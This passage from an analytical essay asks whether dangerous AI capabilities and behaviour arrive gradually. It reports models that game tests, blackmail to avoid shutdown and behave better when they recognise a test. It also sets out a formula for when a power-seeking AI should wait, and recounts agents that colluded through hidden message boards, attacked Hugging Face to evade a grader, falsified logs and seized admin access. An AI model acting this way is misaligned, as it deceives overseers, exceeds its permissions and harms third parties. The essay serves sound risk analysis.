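The same question came up in AI when researchers noticed that language models sometimes gained abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost every answer wrong in two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when they improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded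 that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many tests give credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets a 20-token answer right with probability *p*²⁰.

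| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per token could rise quite smoothly from 80 to 95 per cent, yet success on the whole answer would go from about 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. A model at 70 per cent would usually get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it would score the same as a model that had learned nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, most of the sudden jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities on a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. By choosing a harsh enough score, they could also make ordinary image-recognition systems seem to gain abilities suddenly.

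Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this themselves, writing that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement and that on several tests the probability a model gave to the right answer had been rising well before its score did. So the two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest.

The jump is real even if a smooth curve lies beneath it, because many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and an attack that needs 20 steps fails if any step does. For someone worried about such an attack, the last column of the table shows the danger and the first column is the leading indicator. Partial credit tracks the approach to the jump, roughly as the inverse count did for the pile.

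But Fermi plotted his curve before the pile went critical, while Schaeffer and colleagues chose their scores after the models had succeeded. A smooth measure is much easier to find when one already knows which ability to look for. Even then, people can use it to predict a date only if they know what level is needed, which was Gwern's complaint about the GPT models' benchmark scores.

### Predicting abilities in advance

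Later research has tested whether sudden abilities can be predicted, with mixed results. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models a little further on examples of a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than it otherwise would. By varying the number of examples, they could estimate when a model without the extra training would gain the ability. In some cases the estimate worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. If developers quadrupled their computation every year, this would give about a year of warning, but only for abilities someone had thought to test.

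Schaeffer and a larger group returned to the problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) and found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong answers too. A model may give the right answer a steadily higher probability and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen even more. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probability the model will give each wrong answer, a difficulty that partial credit alone does not remove.

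Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as a different choice of data, could change the trend completely. A smooth curve on one task therefore gives a developer little reason to expect one on another.

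Luck in training may also explain some of the jumps. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times, changing only the random numbers used at the start. On some tasks, a model either learned the skill well or hardly learned it, with few results in between. The proportion of runs that succeeded rose gradually as the models got bigger, but a series with only one run at each size could show a sudden jump. This proportion is the leading indicator. A developer can measure it for small models, but training a very large model dozens of times would cost far too much.

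These studies support limited optimism, because some abilities that look sudden do have a measurable approach, and developers who choose the right task and score can sometimes see them coming. But AI has no agreed counterpart to *k*, not even for AI that improves AI, which people often compare to a chain reaction. So nobody can combine test results into a measure of how far a model is from being able to cause a catastrophe.

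A leading indicator therefore helps only people who already have the theory and the instrument. The physicists in Chicago had both, unlike the guard outside. In AI, it is mostly the companies that have the instruments. They can test a model throughout its training and compare it with smaller ones, while outsiders usually see only the finished product. Since the theory is still weak, even the companies may be measuring the wrong thing.

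## How often technologies jump, and whether AI capabilities do

To find out how unusual the atomic bomb's jump was, AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the span of bridges to the price of books. Ten events clearly advanced at least one trend by a century or more of progress at its previous rate. Some of them affected more than one trend, so 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had such a jump.

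| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
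| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

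Several famous inventions are missing from the list of large jumps. Penicillin did not break the trend in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its time, though the data are poor. The clearest effect of the printing press was to shorten the time it took the number of books to double, from 104 years to 43.

The 32 per cent figure is probably higher than the share for technologies in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and offered rewards for suggestions. AI Impacts therefore calls its results a loose upper bound. The bound isn't strict because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

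The surveyed trends averaged one large, clear jump per thousand years, which would put the chance of one in the next 20 years at about 2 per cent. But many of those years fell in centuries when little changed. For a technology that is improving quickly, it seems better to count progress instead of years, and about 14 per cent of the total improvement in a trend came from such jumps. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at some unknown level of ability, which could lie anywhere above its current level. If AI resembles these trends, the chance that a large jump carries it past that level is about one in seven. The choice of trends probably inflates this figure, but even half of it would be a large chance for a danger this serious.

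All these figures depend on the trend line the researchers drew, as the *Great Eastern* shows. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but the warships Grace used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* could hardly have been more than 11 or 13 years early, because the curve passes every possible size within about that time. In reality, some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. So when a trend is already accelerating steeply, even an enormous leap counts as only a few years of progress.

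### Jumps that another trend gave away

Some of the ten jumps would have surprised only people who were watching the wrong measure. Until 1919 ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic, and passenger liners had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in around 16 hours in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the best liner.

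Aircraft had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' first powered aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But the crossing is at least 1,600 miles, and early aircraft flew a few hundred feet. By the time their range was long enough, 16 years of gains in speed counted towards the Atlantic record all at once.

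The intercontinental missile is a stronger example, because physics required the jump. A ballistic missile uses its engines only at the start and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it must be fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a stone thrown at the most efficient angle moves over the ground at

ground speed = √(gravity × distance ÷ 2)

For 1,600 miles, this formula gives almost 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' data for the crossing, a Lockheed Constellation of 1945, managed 288. Any ballistic missile that could make the crossing in the 1950s would beat that record more than twentyfold. Grace points out that someone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have forecast this jump. Germany's V-2 rocket already flew about 320 kilometres in 1944, at about 2,400 knots by the same formula. It lacked only the range for the crossing,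 so an attentive observer had 13 years' notice before the Soviet Union tested its R-7 missile in August 1957.

Range was a leading indicator in both cases, but only for people who understood why it mattered. Superconductors are a less encouraging case because the accepted theory misled physicists, who took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, which was surprising mainly because of what it was made of. A year later a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

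Sharp changes in the pace of progress often coincide with jumps. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is probably coming.

Some of the survey's results also fit Christiano's expectation that jumps are rare where many people are trying hard. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures, and people seldom care about one feature for its own sake. The Paris Gun fired 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time but wasn't worth building. However, she lists the effect of effort as an open question,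 and the atomic bomb is an exception.

None of this evidence measures how often *danger* jumps. Only three of the ten events were weapons, and one of those, the Paris Gun, carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The missile was dangerous partly because it cut a weapon's travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, which left less time to respond. A measure of speed captures the loss of response time only indirectly. Syphilis was almost the only harm the survey tracked, and it was declining. A survey of sudden increases in harm would need different data, such as deaths per accident or losses per attack.

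### A steady index and abrupt tests

The survey included two AI trends, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead stands out. The other trend was the error rate of the winning program in a yearly contest in labelling photographs. It fell from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, and in 2012 a program called AlexNet cut it to 16.4, only about three years earlier than the previous rate of progress would have predicted. AlexNet's win led most of the field to take up neural networks. The trend before it rests on only two results, but the example suggests that a modest jump on a test can have very large consequences.

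The broadest measure for newer systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests to place models on a single scale. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces it, estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, which is faster than before but fairly steady. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

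Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under comparable conditions.

Both can be true because a test score changes much only within a narrow range of ability. Well outside that range, a model fails or passes nearly everything. Suppose the ARC-AGI-3 score is the chance of solving a puzzle. The odds of success then rose from 1:199 to about 1.7:1, while the index probably rose by about seven points. If each point multiplied the odds by the same amount, about 2.3, the score would still have been below 6 per cent after three points, then risen by 57 percentage points over the next four.

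If the odds grew at a steady rate from March to September, the best score in late July should have been a little under 30 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 30 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. On this rough check, the apparent jump looks more like a steep, continuous climb, although it took less than six months and anyone who looked only in March and September would have missed the scores in between.

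Scores on new tests also tend to start low because designers leave out problems that models can already solve. *GDPx*, a test of professional and scientific work that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published in November, has a best score of 12 per cent. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was far lower than that eight months earlier, so a low score on a new test is a poor reason to think an ability is years away.

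An index can also rise steadily while progress across fields is uneven. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. At the recent rate, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress. These fields are broad, and scores for narrower skills, such as finding flaws in one kind of software, could vary much more.

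A score can also jump without any change to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it remembers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI. The ARC Prize Foundation says that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, since the puzzles are much tidier than the real world. But the 37-point gap is a problem for anyone who relies on tests as a warning, because someone could find a better harness after a model's release, when its developer has finished testing it.

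### Measuring the range of AI

An AI system that writes excellent code but loses track of the task after ten minutes is like an early aircraft that was fast but had too little range to be of much use. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to this range. Its *time horizon* metric is the length of the tasks that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

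METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it revised its set of tasks and found much faster growth in recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, puts the new rate at about tenfold a year. This looks like a change of pace, not a single jump, but it roughly halves the lead time. At the old rate, AI reached a tenth of a given time horizon about 23 months before it reached the full horizon. At the new rate, the interval is about 12 months.

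It also makes the survey's test almost useless for AI. The survey counts only jumps of at least ten years of progress, which on a trend that grows tenfold a year means a factor of at least ten billion. If an AI's time horizon went from one day to a hundred days overnight, it would be only two years ahead of that trend. So AI's lack of a discontinuity in the survey's sense is less reassuring than it sounds.

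METR's tests are meanwhile close to the limit of what they can measure. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. The next month, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such attempts as successes or failures.

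The problem remained in late November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A leading indicator is most valuable just before a sudden effect, but these measurements have become less precise as AI systems have become more capable.

The time horizon may also make AI look more capable than it is in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research work. The length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the usual extrapolations implied. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer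 can mark, whereas real work is messy. This is good evidence against using METR's figures to forecast what AI can do in an office. It is less reassuring about dangers that consist of tidy tasks, such as breaking into a computer, where success is easy to check.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Past trends could stop being a guide if AI takes over the research that produces them. Yudkowsky compared this to a chain reaction, and two papers from September 2026 propose a counterpart to the multiplication factor *k*.

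Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop. Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or computing power if

return on research × gain in capability from better algorithms × gain in research effort from capability > 1

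They set the first factor at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the second at 6.5, meaning that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index. The third factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

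There is almost no direct evidence on the third factor, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit, and the company's models had gained 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

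They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, since experiments also need computing power. Both points suggest the feedback is weaker than 0.56. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. At 15 per cent a point, research effort doubles every five points, and at 9 per cent every eight. If the first doubling took 12 of the 16 points and the second only four, the loop would have been above the threshold by the end. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

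The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and even cutting them to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them where results are easy to check. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

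A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some idea of how many improvements remain after the easy ones have been made. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 per cent each, and AI agents had contributed little. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed. This supports Hanson's view that progress consists of many small steps, but it does not settle how fast the steps would come if AI could take all of them.

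*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold in a different way. It defines a reproduction number as the boost that better AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 they fade. Crossing the threshold does not require any particular level of ability and causes no sudden change in speed, so a company could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. A company could also progress very fast without crossing it, just by spending more.

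In Burtsev's model, the time between an improvement and its use in a new generation of AI limits how fast the reaction can grow, somewhat as delayed neutrons did in the Chicago pile. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and this delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half every six months, which would leave people some time to respond. But the delay may be shrinking. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, although models can finish close together even if each takes a long time to develop.

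Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. The combined number is 1.1, so the industry would be above the threshold even though neither company would be on its own. Someone measuring only inside one company could miss this.

### What the companies have measured

Most of the companies' own figures describe how much they use AI, which is easier to count than what they gain from it. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claims that Claude writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison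 (2026) describes. OpenAI presumably expects to gain something from that spending, but the figure does not measure what it has gained so far.

The best attempt to measure the gain itself is an outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. They estimate that the company's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They are confident that the reason is not faster growth in the computing power used to train models, and guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

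The estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the result falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from all developers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence.

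Progress could also double in speed even if the reaction could not sustain itself. In the simplest version of the economists' model, with constant feedback and fixed training compute, a product of 0.56 eventually makes algorithms improve 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without the feedback. The same formula describes how the pile multiplied stray neutrons before it went critical. METR's result therefore suggests that AI is speeding up AI research substantially, but not that a runaway has begun.

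Whether AI progress looks like a jump depends on which models an observer can see. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have concluded that capabilities stepped up once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. When the unreleased models are included, the rate has increased. These two readings imply quite different futures, and until November only Anthropic had the data to tell which was right. Mowshowitz adds that the finding surprised many people, including METR's own team.

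Outsiders still can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

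METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. It also examined Anthropic's claim that its mid-July models posed little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was low but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

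## Whether dangerous AI behaviour appears first in mild forms

A company could measure its models' abilities perfectly and still be wrong about how they will behave. An AI that can foresee being corrected has a reason to behave well while people can retrain it or switch it off. If they lost that power, its behaviour could change abruptly, even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

Nick Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the possibility that an AI behaves well while it is weak and becomes dangerous once it is strong enough to get its way. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines years in which driverless trucks occasionally crash and military drones sometimes fire at civilians. These accidents come from poor judgement, so smarter systems have fewer of them, and people conclude that smarter AI is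 safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in isolation. It becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, and they release it. The accident statistics were accurate, but they came from systems too weak to gain anything by pretending to be safe.

An AI can turn dangerous without having pretended to be safe. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, but eventually it works out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective. Until then it has no harmful plan to hide, so even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the danger.

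Bostrom also suggests that an AI might malfunction on purpose, so that the engineers learn a false lesson and trust the next system more. This is possible, but if both good behaviour and accidents can be part of a plan, almost no observation counts against the theory. The simpler version, in which the AI behaves well until it can win, is easier to test because it predicts few failed attempts.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* explains how ordinary training could produce such a system. It describes a hypothetical AI called Alex that understands how people train it. While people are in control, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing safe. Because human judges make systematic mistakes, deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training could therefore teach Alex to deceive people even if no developer intends it.

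### When an AI would wait

Suppose an AI cares only about eventually gaining control, and a failed attempt would end its chances for good. It should then wait if

chance that its aims survive until later × chance of success later > chance of success now

Suppose an AI system's attempt at something dangerous would have a 10 per cent chance of success now and a 50 per cent chance in a year. If there is a 90 per cent chance that its developers will have replaced it by then with a system that has other aims, waiting gives it only a 5 per cent chance of success, so it should try now. The attempt would probably fail and give people a warning. If the chance of replacement is only 20 per cent, waiting gives it a 40 per cent chance of success, so it should wait, and people would get no warning during that year.

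In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a reason why a hostile model might not hurry to act, even though companies replace their models often. He expected advanced AI systems to be very similar, because training one costs far more than running copies of it. Most organisations would use copies of the leading system, and the rest would imitate how its developer had built it. If that system had hidden aims, its successors would probably share them, so it would lose little by being replaced. The copies could also coordinate easily and act at the same time, so their attempt would be less likely to fail.

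Hubinger therefore expected no warning shot for deception. By "warning shot" he meant a case in which an AI already in use causes obvious harm while trying to avoid detection. Deception that researchers found in a laboratory would not count.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He expected warning shots by default, because AI systems that are bad at deception will make mistakes that people catch. He also asked why an AI would save its deception for taking over the world. It might instead trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, as human swindlers are well known to do. If no such warnings came, he thought the likely explanation would be a sudden jump from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can jointly carry out a takeover.

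Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, replied that no jump is necessary. He argued that if an AI becomes good at deceiving people and judging its chances of success before it is able to take over, its first takeover attempt will succeed, even if each ability improves gradually. He compared this to a ship's crew who keep quiet about a mutiny until enough of them are ready to join.

Shah accepted that a successful takeover might come without a failed one before it, but he did not accept that lesser deceptions would be missing too. He gave rough probabilities for several levels of warning, assuming that abilities grow without a jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of that much damage are doing a significant amount of work.

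| Level of warning | One of Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | An assistant claims it can't use a scheduling tool, because it prefers email | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI secretly plans to blow up an enemy building, and does so | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

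Shah, Hubinger and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the middle of the table, which covers serious harm short of a failed takeover. Shah thought such harm was likely, while Hubinger did not expect deception to cause any before it was too late. Kokotajlo thought it plausible if AI advanced slowly, but said its absence would not prove that there had been a jump. None of the three disputed that researchers would find signs of deception in tests, and none was confident of seeing a failed takeover.

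The mutiny shows why the most serious crimes may come without smaller attempts first. But unhappy crews also grumble, steal and desert, which gives an attentive captain some warning. An AI would give no such signs only if it also held back from minor misbehaviour.

### Tests that models recognise

By 2020 there were already mild examples of AI systems misleading people. Shah mentioned a robot hand that learned to move in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The system was not aware that it was deceiving anyone. Later language models could describe their situation in words, and some behaved differently when they classified it as a test.

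In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which a model handled email for an invented company. The model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else may explain part of the difference.

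Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported stronger evidence in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But making a model more aware of being tested also reduced covert behaviour, and making it less aware increased such behaviour, so they could not rule out that this awareness caused some of the improvement. During an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

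A developer could be misled if, for example, a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the developer measures |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 1% |

The measured rate falls by about 90%, but the model is just as likely as before to misbehave when it believes a situation is real. The true share of recognised tests could also be higher than reported, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

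None of this shows that the models were waiting for a chance to seize power, since a model might behave well in a test because it learned in training what evaluators like. But the cause matters little to someone using the test as a warning, because good results become less informative either way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents have also misbehaved outside experiments designed to tempt them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only cases that someone noticed and reported.

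METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded from the study that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR published the study in May, about seven weeks before the most serious incident so far.

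That incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through a specified flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reports that some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store.

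By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated marker would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the marker worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

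At least a fifth of the agents METR studied also showed clear interest in falsifying the record, and about 7 per cent made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials. Wherever the agents explained themselves, they wanted to fool the automated marker, not people. They wrote these plans openly in their reasoning, which a human investigator could read.

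The attack came after milder events and before a more serious one. The dates come from METR's report, which takes those of the other events from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Since May | Agents use unsanctioned message boards during training |
| 26 June | A model gains administrator access to the shared software store |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
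| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| By 19 July | Agents gain administrator rights on part of OpenAI's own infrastructure |

This looks like the sequence a gradualist would expect, but it happened quickly. The attack came about two months after the message boards in training, and the break-in came less than three days after the main board.

In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards.

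### How the predictions fared

Shah's prediction did better than Hubinger's, as far as these incidents can test them. Breaking into a company is comparable to a crime and was major news, and people found out about it well before any AI could take over. However, the attack doesn't quite meet Hubinger's definition. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the agents hid their actions mainly from a marking program. Hubinger could fairly say that he meant systems that fool their developers, which these agents hardly tried to do.

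Hubinger correctly predicted that copies of the same system would find it easy to cooperate. Hundreds of agents that nobody had introduced to one another formed teams within days. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Training may explain part of this, since a researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations. But their cooperation was far from perfect. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

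The attack also fits Kokotajlo's account, although it was the kind of event he thought might not happen. The agents were good at breaking into computers but bad at judging their situation, as their mistake about the marker shows. Their aims were small and immediate, and many had limited time left. An AI like that has little reason to wait, so it produces warnings, but one with long-term aims and a good idea of its chances might wait and produce none.

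Some AI agents have already weighed the risks of misbehaving against the benefits. One estimated that tampering with the marking process had more than a 10 per cent chance, and perhaps more than 20 per cent, of spoiling its own task, and could help in less than 5 per cent of cases. It therefore gave up the idea and removed what it had prepared. The agent was only protecting a test score, but the same kind of calculation would lead a more ambitious system, such as one planning to escape human control, to wait.

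The attack also complicates the evidence on test awareness, because the agents knew they were being tested and still did not behave well. They focused on what they thought the marker would check, so awareness of a test probably improves behaviour only when a model believes the test measures good behaviour.

### Two readings of the same incidents

A gradualist would read these incidents as the milder precedents that Christiano and Hanson would expect. Severity rose in steps, from cheating by single agents to cheating by organised groups. The agents were clumsy, and investigators could reconstruct most of what they had done. Bostrom's story includes a reassuring period in which smarter systems have fewer accidents, but the record up to the attack contains no such period. If anything, the incidents became more serious as the agents became more capable, which is worrying but also gives mild reason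 to expect warning signs.

On the pessimistic reading, the incidents show how weaker systems fail but provide little evidence about stronger ones. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes a similar view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last clear one. The agents made little effort to be secretive, but she thinks they could easily have been secretive if they had been trying to fool people instead of a marking program.

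Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra writes that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" from such cases to a full takeover by AI. If this impression is roughly right, a second step of the same size would cover the rest of the distance, as a single slip did in the accidents at Los Alamos.

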